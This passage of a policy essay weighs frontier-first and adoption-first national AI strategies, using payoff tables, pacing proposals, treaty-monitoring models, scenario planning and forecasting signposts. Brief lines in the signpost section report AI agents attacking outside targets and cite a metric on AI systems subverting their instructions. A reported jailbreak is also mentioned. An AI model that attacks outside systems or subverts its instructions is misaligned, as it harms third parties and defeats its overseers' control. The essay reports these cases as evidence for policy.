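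They argue that governments increasingly recognize the danger, citing expert statements, safety summits and the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so official concern has not grown steadily.

### Risks from spreading AI widely

An adoption-first strategy creates risks even if nobody races, most obviously that more people could misuse capable models. Abiri expects frontier models to help groups with modest resources make biological weapons that only a few state laboratories could make before. Abiri blames weak oversight for this danger. Some safeguards, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would still allow wide use of AI.

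The danger is greater with open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. The software developer Simon Willison describes a dispute over them in the summer of 2026. Anthropic warned that people could misuse models for cyber or biological attacks and wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation, but said it had never advocated banning open-weight models.

Exporting chips could also let more countries join a later race. In Gan's model, a rival six months behind the leader normally needs 12 months to catch up if the leader pauses. A rival with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months, even without copying. Spreading compute could therefore leave the leader less time for caution.

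Dependence on AI is a slower danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a future in which each AI system does what its user wants, but competition makes people hand over more and more decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. After the June 2026 order against Anthropic, customers could still use its older models. But if hospitals and power grids relied on one AI system for most decisions, a government might hesitate to shut it down even after finding a dangerous flaw.

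Adoption also has safety benefits. A country that is not trying to dominate its rivals gives them less reason to race or attack. Everyday use can reveal failures while models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe, and defenders can practice with the tools attackers will use. If hospitals, banks and software companies get the best closed models first, they can find and fix flaws before open-weight models catch up, which recently took 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. This benefit requires both a frontier lead and wide adoption by defenders.

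Which strategy carries less catastrophic risk probably depends on takeoff speed. If AI improves gradually, society can learn from small failures before larger ones become possible. In a fast takeoff, much of that experience would be out of date before institutions could use it.

### Adding catastrophe to the payoff table

In the original payoff table, frontier-first was better by 30 in the fast future and adoption-first was better by 4 in the gradual one. Suppose a catastrophe would lower the payoff by 60, and racing raises its probability by 10 percentage points in the fast future. The expected loss of 6 reduces frontier-first's advantage there to 24, so the probability of a fast future at which the two strategies break even rises from 12% to 4/28, or about 14%.

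| Added chance of catastrophe | Expected cost | Advantage left in the fast future | Break-even probability of the fast future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 30 | 12% |
| 10 points | 6 | 24 | 14% |
| 30 points | 18 | 12 | 25% |
| 50 points | 30 | 0 | None, because frontier-first is never better on average |

The loss of 60 from a catastrophe is only twice the value of the lead, which is low for an event that could kill 100 million people. If the loss were 600, a 5-point increase in the chance of catastrophe would cancel the whole advantage. The government should count only the chance that its own decision to race adds. If a rival's race already created a 40% chance of catastrophe and joining in raised it to 45%, the added chance would be 5 points.

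Adoption-first needs a risk term too. Suppose wide release makes the same catastrophe 4 points likelier in the fast future and 2 points likelier in the gradual one, for expected losses of 2.4 and 1.2. If racing still adds 10 points to the risk in the fast future, frontier-first is better by 26.4 there, while adoption-first is better by 2.8 in the gradual future. The break-even probability of the fast future is 2.8/29.2, or about 10%, which is lower than in the original table. Catastrophic risk can therefore strengthen the case for either strategy.

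### Proposals to slow down

A government could also limit the speed of frontier development while still promoting adoption. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", with 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they are not asking for a slowdown now. Fortune (2026) describes the letter's wording as careful and slightly vague, which may have made it easier for people with different views to sign.

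Amodei's September essay proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that democracies coordinate limits on the pace of AI, and that the United States seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would also require risk assessments, testing and speed limits on AI that improves AI. Amodei still opposes a pause because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are large, and careful developers can build it safely.

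The proposed speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help improve the next one, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström considers Anthropic's own 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop.

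If today's AI were six model generations away from a dangerous level, a wait of 14 days per generation would add 12 weeks in total. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. But researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait, so the real delay would be shorter.

Other critics question who should be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, David Sacks thinks the labs can slow down without asking for anything in return, and prefers product liability to government approval. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks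 said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Liability could discourage harms that a company can afford to pay for, but no company could compensate the victims of a global catastrophe. Voluntary restraint also leaves each lab afraid that its competitors will continue.

A badly timed national speed limit could increase the danger. In Gan's model, a monthly limit on risk makes the leader's development safer, but if the rival keeps racing, it raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leader mostly late in the takeoff, when the rival can catch up using AI that is highly capable but less safe. If the leader instead spreads the delay across the whole takeoff, using 5% of its compute for capability research and 25% for safety research, the chance falls to 41%.

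### How long an agreement with a rival could last

If both countries pause, neither loses ground, but each might be tempted to continue secretly. Gan shows that this temptation grows because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later makes faster progress. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started secretly at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started a year in, and 5.7 months if it started two years in, even though the visible gap never changes.

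Gan then calculates when monitoring can still deter cheating:

1. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating without being caught in time is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.
2. A country that is caught cheating ends up in the open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1), or about 32%.
3. When catching up takes less time, inspectors have less time to find the secret program, so a 32% chance of detection costs more.
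4. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, because that is all it gains from the agreement compared with a race. In the base example, 1.5 buys enough monitoring only if catching up takes at least 6.9 months.

The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months shortly before the end of month 19.

| Case | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Base example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
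| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Countries with equal AI and compute, where a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Follower six months behind, with compute equal to the leader's | Never |

Shared safety research helps by making the agreement safer and therefore more valuable to keep. Cheaper monitoring helps even more, which supports the letter's request to develop the tools for it before anyone needs them.

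The dates depend on the payoffs, which Gan chose for illustration. Because the chance of detection is only 32%, a country that cheated would get away with it about two times in three, so the agreement depends on both governments calculating correctly. If they believed a race was as dangerous as the model's 80% figure implies, the leader would at first rather let the rival advance than restart the race. Its threat to do so would not be credible, and cooperation could hold only from about month 6 to month 10.

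A government that wants to negotiate a slowdown has a reason to protect its lead in compute, even if it never intends to race. If it sells so many chips that its rival's compute approaches its own, an agreement may become impossible before talks begin.

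## Strategies that hold up under different futures

Governments have to plan power lines, license chip exports and hire experts before they know how soon powerful AI will arrive or how easily rivals will copy it. After interviewing senior national security leaders for OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI's future is unclear enough to allow "radically different, and often incompatible" pictures of international security. Governments can therefore look for measures that work in several futures, and be careful with measures that work in only one and are hard to reverse.

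### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

In their *Foreign Affairs* essay, Sullivan and Feldman propose a way to do this, starting from three questions with two possible answers each:

- Will AI reach superintelligence and improve itself, or stay "bounded and jagged", meaning powerful but uneven across tasks and limited for an extended period?
- Is it hard or easy to catch up with a breakthrough?
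- Is China racing for the frontier, or concentrating on adoption and planning to copy American advances?

The answers combine into eight possible worlds, each with its own priority for the United States.

| World | AI progress | Catch-up | China | American priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first and secure it, while managing the risk of losing control |
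| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Use the lead responsibly, slow down for safety and share access with allies |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Keep up at the frontier and build defenses against AI-enabled attacks |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defenses, and spread American AI and robotics |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Fund research steadily and get AI into wide use at home and abroad |
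| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for safety, medicine, education and industry |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Win foreign users quickly while innovating at least as fast as China |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

The case for a frontier-first strategy is strongest in World 1. Sullivan and Feldman think this world might require a "Manhattan Project 2.0", with public money, great secrecy and perhaps wider emergency powers over industry. Worlds 7 and 8 are closest to the adoption-first view. In Worlds 2 and 6, the United States would have enough of a lead that it would not need to pursue either strategy at full speed.

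The same policy can be valuable in one world and harmful in another. In World 1, Sullivan and Feldman would make export controls as tight as the government can enforce. In World 3, the value of controls depends on why catching up is easy. They would be almost useless if China had good chips of its own, but could still slow China down if it relied on theft or distillation. In World 7, they could hurt American companies' efforts to win foreign users.

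One world can also turn into another. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence in World 2, China would start racing "overnight". American policy also affects how likely each world is, since looser chip controls make catching up easier.

### From a base case to a strategy

Sullivan and Feldman do not say which world is most likely. They recommend that officials:

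1. Choose a *base case*, the world they consider most likely, and check that each major policy makes sense in it.
2. Find the worlds where the country is most exposed, and look for ways to avoid or limit the worst outcomes there, even if those worlds seem unlikely.
3. Prefer policies that work in several worlds or that the government can reverse, and identify those that would do damage if the base case proved wrong.

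They also want a plan ready for each of the eight worlds, and regular updates to the odds.

Officials who choose World 8 as their base case might favor chip sales, cloud contracts and open-weight releases, all of which help American technology spread. They would then test these policies against World 1. Chips already delivered to China would strengthen a rival in a close race, and nobody could recall published weights. Cloud contracts with foreign customers would do less harm because the provider could end them. The officials could therefore promote cloud services freely, limit chip sales, and wait before releasing the weights of the most capable models.

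The second step is easy to neglect. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) point out that American leaders could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but had mostly not planned for the hardest forms these events might take.

Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, groups forecasters differently in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (2025). Sprinters expect AGI soon, marathoners expect gradual change one industry at a time, and skeptics expect AGI to take decades if it comes at all. Sprinters can limit their losses by sharing the cost of data centers with allies, though this could give Chinese companies access to the chips. Skeptics can do little but monitor progress. If they are wrong, the country must accept Chinese dominance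 or spend more to catch up than it would have spent at the start.

Joseph Webster recommends the marathoners' approach for now, because the United States can scale it up or down as evidence arrives. He gave this advice in August 2025, when he thought AGI was unlikely in the near term. The approach works only if there is enough time to scale up. A large American data center takes about two years to build, so a government that waits until 2027 for clear evidence might not have the extra compute until 2029. Preparing sites, permits and power connections in advance would shorten the delay and cost much less than buying the chips early. Webster similarly suggests laying the groundwork for a very large AGI data center without committing to build it.

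### Robust decision-making and regret

*Robust decision-making* is a more formal way to compare policies when nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the possible futures. Researchers at RAND developed it around 2000. Analysts test several policies in a wide range of futures and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them, rather than the best policy for one forecast.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) illustrates the method with a study of climate policy. The analysts modeled how people adopt new energy technologies, then compared carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a combination of the two. They selected 1,611 plausible sets of assumptions to represent a much larger number, and identified the five assumptions that mattered most to the choice of policy. They found that the combination could work better than taxes alone if preferences varied from person to person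 and either people learned by using the technologies or widespread adoption made them cheaper. The method's last step is to search for futures in which the recommended policy fails, and to revise the policy if necessary.

A policy's *regret* is how far its payoff falls short of that of the best policy for the future that actually occurs. A cautious decision-maker can choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies this rule to climate policies under 100 different models. As the title indicates, the robust policy cuts emissions faster, so the cautious policy is not always the more gradual one.

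The earlier payoff tables for adoption-first and frontier-first illustrate the rule. In the first example, rivals can easily catch up, and a mixed strategy is also an option.

| Easy catch-up | Payoff if gradual | Payoff if fast | Regret if gradual | Regret if fast | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption-first | 10 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Frontier-first | 6 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Mix | 9 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

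The mix is never the best choice in hindsight, but it is never more than 1 below the best. The result changes when catching up is hard and the fast future has much higher stakes.

| High stakes | Payoff if gradual | Payoff if fast | Regret if gradual | Regret if fast | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption-first | 10 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Frontier-first | 6 | 30 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Mix | 9 | 22 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

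In both tables, the mix keeps about three quarters of the better pure strategy's advantage in each future. It loses 1 when that advantage is 4, but 8 when it is 30. Frontier-first has the smallest maximum regret because it never falls more than 4 short of the best strategy, so a hedge is not always the safest choice.

Other reasonable rules can give a different answer from the same table. Someone who wants the best worst-case payoff would choose the mix, because it never scores below 9, while frontier-first can score as low as 6. If they trust a probability estimate, they would compare average payoffs instead. In the high-stakes table, the mix has the highest average if the chance of the fast future is between about 4% and 27%. With easy catch-up, the range is 25% to 75%.

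Catastrophic risk can also make the mix the safer choice under the regret rule. Suppose again that a catastrophe lowers the payoff by 60. If frontier-first raises the probability of catastrophe by 30 percentage points in the high-stakes fast future, its payoff there falls from 30 to 12. If the mix adds half as much risk, its payoff falls from 22 to 13. The maximum regret is then 1 for the mix, 4 for frontier-first and 13 for adoption-first.

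### Testing eight measures

Many analysts look for policies they expect to be worthwhile under any forecast. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that its expert panels strongly agreed on the importance of "no-regrets" actions, which improve a government's preparedness without requiring a confident prediction about AI. In RAND's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) compare six broad national strategies and also end with "no-regret" steps. "Low-regret" is usually the more accurate term, because almost every policy uses money or staff that would be more useful elsewhere in some futures.

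In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues set five conditions for a low-regret policy. It should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should not slow the spread of existing AI. It should cost little or bring clear benefits even if AI never automates AI research. It should not put careful laboratories and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that people in power could easily misuse.

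The table tests eight measures in two contrasting futures.

| Measure | AI improves gradually and rivals copy it easily | Superintelligence is near and hard to copy | Can the government undo it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy supply | Supports AI users and other industries | Supports training, if ready in time | Partly, since other customers can use the power | Robust |
| Security of model weights | Modest benefit | Essential | Yes | Robust |
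| Government testing | Builds trust and finds flaws | Warns of dangerous capabilities | Yes | Robust |
| Domestic adoption | The main source of benefits | Smaller benefits, but needs few chips | Mostly | Robust |
| Societal defenses | Help against ordinary hackers and diseases | Essential | Yes | Robust |
| Revocable cloud access | Earns revenue, but customers want guarantees | Lets labs take back compute | Future access only | Fairly robust with allies |
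| Conditional chip exports | Win customers | Give up scarce compute | Not after delivery | A bet, larger with rivals than allies |
| Open-weight frontier releases | Attract developers worldwide | Give rivals and attackers the model | No | An irreversible bet |

**Energy** is useful in almost every future, but sprinters want huge power supplies for a few training sites as soon as possible, while marathoners want smaller sites near users. Fist and colleagues note that new transmission projects take about ten years on average, so a line begun in December 2026 would contribute nothing to a takeoff in 2027. Connecting data centers to the grid faster if they agree to use less power when it is congested could help much sooner. To limit the cost of building too much, Fist and colleagues would have developers pay into an insurance pool that protects other electricity customers if a promised data center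 never opens.

**Securing model weights** is a cheap way to avoid an irreversible loss. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that a laboratory with secure weights can delay releasing a dangerous model, but a foreign government that already has a copy can use it immediately. Fist and colleagues say that well-resourced states can currently steal weights from AI companies. They cite RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a small trial of a highly secure data center and $277–345 million for a larger version. Even the larger version would cost about 3% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Security is worth less in Worlds 7 and 8, where rivals can soon match a model without stealing it.

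**Government testing** gives officials better information whichever strategy they choose. Fist and colleagues recommend at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the US testing center. Winter and Bullock would avoid strict rules for now but build the government's ability to regulate well if it later has to. They argue that this work cannot wait for clear evidence, because hiring experts and setting up secure testing take years.

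They acknowledge that a more capable regulator might intervene too often. The June 2026 order against Anthropic gives some support to both this worry and their plan. The Commerce Department used its existing powers to remove two models, but better testing might have shown sooner how serious the reported jailbreak was.

**Domestic adoption** is a low-regret strategy when it means training workers and advising small firms. These measures would matter less in World 1, but a country would still need people who could use its AI.

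**Societal defenses** include fixing flaws in widely used software and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Fist and colleagues also recommend spending $80 million a year to detect new diseases early, which would be useful in a natural pandemic even if AI never helped anyone make a biological weapon. These defenses matter most when rivals catch up easily, because attackers may then have nearly the same AI within months.

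Defenses could also reduce the pressure to race, because a rival has less to gain from being first if its opponent can withstand an attack and recover. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making AI systems and their supporting infrastructure more resilient instead of joining an all-out race. They draw on how the United States and the Soviet Union stabilized their nuclear rivalry.

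Companies have too little reason to pay for such defenses themselves. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) explains that the benefits are spread across society, while the costs fall on whoever slows development or keeps emergency capacity ready. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would record their plans for particular emergencies, so that officials could find gaps and conflicts before a crisis. Mengesha still thinks that preventing existential disasters is a better investment than preparing to recover from them.

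### Measures that are hard to take back

Even cloud access is only partly revocable, because customers keep any models they have already trained. Fist and colleagues report that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia GB300 chips it rented in Thailand. Closing the account now would stop further training there but would not take back K3. Cloud access is therefore a better hedge when customers use it to run finished models than to train new ones.

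Conditions on chip exports reduce some risks but do not make the exports reversible. Fist and colleagues think location checks could allow more exports to allies, but the checks cannot recover a chip that has reached the wrong country. Exports to China are riskier than exports to allies. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) says relaxing export controls would give up one of the most decisive advantages the United States and its allies have.

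The value of tighter controls also depends on which future arrives, although Fist and colleagues include them among their low-regret measures. They estimate that controls, protection against distillation and better security could extend the American lead from about eight months to over two years. This would be very valuable in Worlds 1 and 5, but less so in Worlds 7 and 8, where controls could make it harder to win customers. New controls on chipmaking equipment would come too late for a takeoff in 2027.

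Open-weight release of a frontier model is the hardest measure to undo, so waiting is often valuable. Suppose that releasing a model today brings a benefit of 5 if it is safe and a loss of 30 if it is dangerous. Waiting six months reveals which it is, but costs some foreign users, so releasing a safe model then brings only 3. Nobody releases a dangerous one, for a payoff of 0. If the chance of danger is 10%, the averages are:

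- release now: 5 × 0.9 − 30 × 0.1 = 1.5
- wait: 3 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 2.7

Waiting to release a model is better whenever the chance of danger is above about 6%. If a rival has already published an equally capable model, waiting prevents much less harm. An older model can therefore be reasonable to release even when a frontier model is not.

### Whether hedges spread resources too thin

A hedge can fail if doing half of two things achieves neither. The mix in the high-stakes table scores 22 in the fast future only because it keeps the country close enough to the frontier. If diverting some chips let a rival win and the mix scored only 5, it would not have the highest average at any probability of the fast future. Adoption-first would be better when that probability is low and frontier-first when it is high.

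This is a serious objection to dividing scarce chips equally between research and exports, but a much weaker one to the cheaper measures. CAISI's proposed budget, the disease warning system and the larger secure data center would together cost about $509 million in the first year. That is about 15% of the $3.3 billion that Joseph Webster says the federal government spent on AI research and development in fiscal year 2025.

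But preparation is limited by the supply of experts as well as by money. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, because even a 5% chance of making a difference would justify the cost. But they also report that private AI salaries can be many times higher than government ones. A well-funded testing center may still lack experts, and those it hires might otherwise have done safety research at a laboratory.

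The government can hedge more effectively by paying for what companies neglect, such as defenses, testing and help for small firms, than by splitting its budget evenly between the frontier and adoption. Sullivan and Feldman observe that many leading American labs are betting on superintelligence and spend more on huge training runs than on safe or widespread use. With an even split of government money, the country as a whole would still lean strongly toward the frontier.

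### Why allies may distrust revocable offers

The June 2026 order against Anthropic gave foreign buyers a reason not to rely on access that Washington can withdraw. Sullivan had already argued that future administrations would have to work hard, probably for many years, to regain credibility with allies.

A hedge is less valuable in both futures if allies distrust the United States. If they buy from someone else, the United States loses revenue in the gradual future and has less compute to reclaim from foreign users in the fast one. It would also start World 2 with little of the trust that Sullivan and Feldman think it would need to lead other democracies.

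A partial guarantee could reduce the problem. For example, an American cloud company could promise an ally permanent use of 60,000 of a data center's 100,000 chips and reserve the right to reclaim the rest with a month's notice. The ally could run its essential services on the guaranteed chips. The United States would give up some flexibility, and the ally would still have to believe the promise.

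### Probabilities hidden by the eight worlds

Listing eight worlds can make them look equally likely. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance of superintelligence, a 50% chance that catching up is hard and a 30% chance that China races. If these were independent, World 1 would have a probability of 4.5%. But China would probably be more likely to race if superintelligence looked achievable. If its chance of racing in that case were 80%, the probability of World 1 would be 12%.

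Counting worlds can therefore mislead. A policy could work in seven of the eight and still be a bad choice if the eighth is both likely and disastrous. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss a similar problem with robust decision-making. Analysts who measure robustness by the number of futures in which a policy succeeds may be using probabilities without admitting it, even though they chose the method because they had no reliable ones. Mogensen and Thorstad think this objection may have an answer. Officials can at least test a policy with several sets of probabilities and report which ones would change the decision.

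Sullivan and Feldman accept that each question has answers between the two extremes, and recommend thinking in probabilities. Their choice of questions also matters. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Brandt and Segal asked foreign policy experts about frontier capabilities and how the world might govern them, and placed the answers on a grid of four worlds. Governance is therefore a main question in their grid, unlike in Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds.

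The larger omission is that Sullivan and Feldman ask whether AI will reach superintelligence, but not when. Their four worlds with superintelligence don't distinguish between its arrival in 2028 and in 2045, although a new transmission line would be ready only by the later date. Officials could fix this by splitting each of those four worlds into an early and a late version, but they would then have twelve worlds in all to plan for.

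### Whose advantage counts as success

Sullivan and Feldman define success as greater security, widely shared prosperity and stronger democratic values for the United States and its allies. They also want to preserve American advantages over China. Other goals would change the priorities in the table. A French official might see World 2 mainly as a danger of dependence on Washington. Someone mainly concerned about catastrophe might worry most about World 3, where several countries and perhaps terrorists could soon have superintelligence.

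Some American analysts also question the premise of an arms race. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* suggests that AI might reward a strategy of restraint. Sullivan says in a later essay that the contest with China has no finish line, and that beating China by some measure would still be a failure if Americans were no safer and had no more opportunity.

These disagreements matter most for policies whose value comes from staying ahead of another country, such as chip controls and research secrecy. They matter much less for disease detection, secure software and worker training, which would be useful to France or China as well as the United States.

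## Signposts for changing strategy

Hedging gives a government time to learn, but officials can easily waste that time if they haven't decided what evidence would change their minds. A *signpost* is an observable event or measurement that planners name in advance as a reason to revise a forecast and the strategy built on it. A *trigger* is the value of a signpost at which a planned response begins.

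The idea of signposts comes partly from military planning. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a RAND study for the US Army, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) advised planners to list the assumptions behind a plan and watch for signs that one is becoming vulnerable. A frontier-first strategy assumes that a lead will be valuable and hard to copy, while an adoption-first strategy assumes that there is enough time for wide use to bring benefits.

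### What makes a good signpost

A good signpost is much more likely in one future than in another. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a guide for intelligence analysts, calls this quality "diagnosticity". The share of a lab's code that AI writes is not very diagnostic, because it could rise whether progress is fast or gradual. As Sarma and colleagues point out, labs may need more automation just to maintain their current pace. A measured increase in the pace of progress is better evidence of a takeoff.

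The sign also has to appear early enough to act on. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes how Dutch flood planners can find the latest safe date for a decision by taking the date when the current defenses will stop being adequate and subtracting the time needed to prepare and build the next ones. By the same reasoning, a sign that appears a year before an AI takeoff is too late for starting a data center that takes two years to build, but early enough for closing a rival's cloud accounts.

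Measurements close to the cause of a change usually give the earliest warning. Global sea level shows a trend sooner than flood damage does, because many other things affect the damage. In AI, research speed is closer to the cause than national productivity, so it would usually show a change sooner. But Haasnoot and colleagues note that measured effects may convince decision-makers more, so officials may be tempted to wait for them.

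Finally, a good signpost is hard to fake or misread. Dewar and colleagues explain that one United Nations peacekeeping mission would not show that the UN was replacing the United States as the world's policeman. Similarly, the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 did not show that China had caught up in AI. Developers can also train a model to do well on a well-known test, or hide their progress by holding back a release. Even tests that nobody games become less useful over time, and Kinniment and colleagues report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

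Dewar and colleagues give an example from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the Troll gas field. The investment assumed that gas prices would stay high, partly because European countries informally limited the Soviet Union to 35% of their market. Shell's planners thought a political thaw could end that limit, so they identified Soviet reformers whose rise would suggest a thaw was coming, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985, while the limit was still in place, Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as an adviser, which he would not have done just to mislead an oil company.

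### Eight signposts for AI strategy

The delays in this table are rough estimates of the time between a change and reliable evidence of it.

| Signpost | What it would favor | Who can measure it | Delay | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research speeds up | Frontier-first | Labs, and evaluators with inside access | Several months | Human discoveries from earlier years arrive all at once |
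| Internal models pull further ahead of released ones | Frontier-first | Labs, and governments if labs report to them | Until release or inspection | A lab lacks the chips to serve a large model, or is still testing its safety |
| Followers' lag shrinks | Adoption-first | Government testing centers, Epoch AI | One to three months after a release | The leader is between releases |
| Prices for a fixed capability fall | Adoption-first | Anyone who buys access | Weeks | Companies are selling at a loss to win customers |
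| Adoption raises productivity | Adoption-first | Statistical agencies, researchers who study firms | One to several years | Firms cut staff in a downturn, or agencies revise the data |
| Chinese frontier spending and chip output rise | Frontier-first, if China is racing | Intelligence agencies, chip analysts | Months, or over a year for secret projects | The chips are for serving customers |
| Customers switch suppliers easily | Use at home over foreign market share | Cloud companies, investors | Three to six months | A temporary discount or an outage |
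| Models fail safety tests more often | Slower frontier development | Labs, government testing centers | Days to months | Tests are stricter, or labs disclose more |

In December 2026 the readings conflict, and some hardly exist.

| Signpost | Reading in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Research speed | About twice the earlier rate at Anthropic, by METR's estimate |
| Internal and released models | Labs have stronger unreleased models, but nobody publishes a regular measure of the gap |
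| Followers' lag | Four to eight months in mid-2026, and probably longer since the autumn releases |
| Prices | Falling fast for older capability, by up to 45 times in five months on some cyber tasks |
| Productivity | No clear national gain, and no rise in the share of firms reporting an effect on profit |
| Chinese spending and chips | Unclear, since Beijing limited imports of American chips while official interest in AGI grew |
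| Switching | Apparently easy for models, much harder for cloud services |
| Safety tests | Several serious failures since the summer, including attacks by OpenAI's agents on outside targets |

Research speed is probably the most important of the eight signposts, and its reading is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

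*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a less dramatic reading of the same data, in which capability jumped once when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, then grew at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's main estimate.

Better measurement would require cooperation from the labs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 metrics, including how researchers spend their time, how often AI systems subvert their instructions, and how much research spending goes to capital such as compute instead of staff. It recommends using several together because none tracks automation perfectly. Labs could report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry, and outsiders could estimate other figures from public sources. Labs could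 also give officials, in confidence, the completion date and test scores of each new model to show the gap between internal and released models.

### Updating a forecast after a signal

Suppose, for illustration, that a government thinks there is a 30% chance of the fast future. It then sees a signal that would appear in 60% of fast futures and 20% of gradual ones.

- Fast future with the signal: 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18
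- Gradual future with the signal: 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14
- Updated probability of the fast future: 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.14) = 56%

In the earlier payoff tables, frontier-first was the better choice when the chance of the fast future was above 50% if rivals could easily catch up, or above 12% if they could not. A government that expects easy catch-up should therefore switch to frontier-first after this signal, while one that expects catch-up to be hard should already have chosen it when that chance was 30%.

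If the signal does not appear, the probability falls to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.56), or about 18%. That is still above the 12% threshold, so a government that expects hard catch-up would choose frontier-first whether or not the signal appears. It would learn more from a signpost that tests how easily rivals can copy the leader.

If a backlog of human discoveries could also produce the signal, it might appear in 40% of gradual futures instead of 20%. The updated probability would be only 39%, which is too low to justify a change if catch-up is easy. Officials should therefore estimate how common this innocent explanation is before they see the signal, when they have less reason to bias the estimate.

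A second, independent signal of the same strength would raise the probability from 56% to 79%. But AI signals are often not independent. METR's estimate of research speed influenced the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, so an official who treats the two as separate evidence partly counts the same data twice. Haasnoot and colleagues warn that planners become overconfident if they don't correct for such correlations.

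### Why a government may see a signal and not act

Officials can be left with a conclusion they cannot check because the evidence is secret. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's assessment, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers. That is a legitimate reason, but a minister asked to cancel an export deal may then have to rely on METR's judgment. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it would not be enough to establish whether the assessment is right.

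Past investment is another obstacle. Dewar and colleagues observe that organizations usually make major investments based on their assumptions, so they tend to see any threat to those assumptions as bad news. A ministry that has spent years promoting AI exports may look harder for reasons to dismiss a sign of fast takeoff than for reasons to believe it.

Continuing can also be the right choice. Suppose a foreign data center costs 10 and the government has already spent 7. After a signal, the government expects the finished center to be worth only 5. It would not start the project now, but finishing costs only 3 more, for a net gain of 2. If the remaining chips have a better use at home, officials should count the value of that use as part of the cost of finishing.

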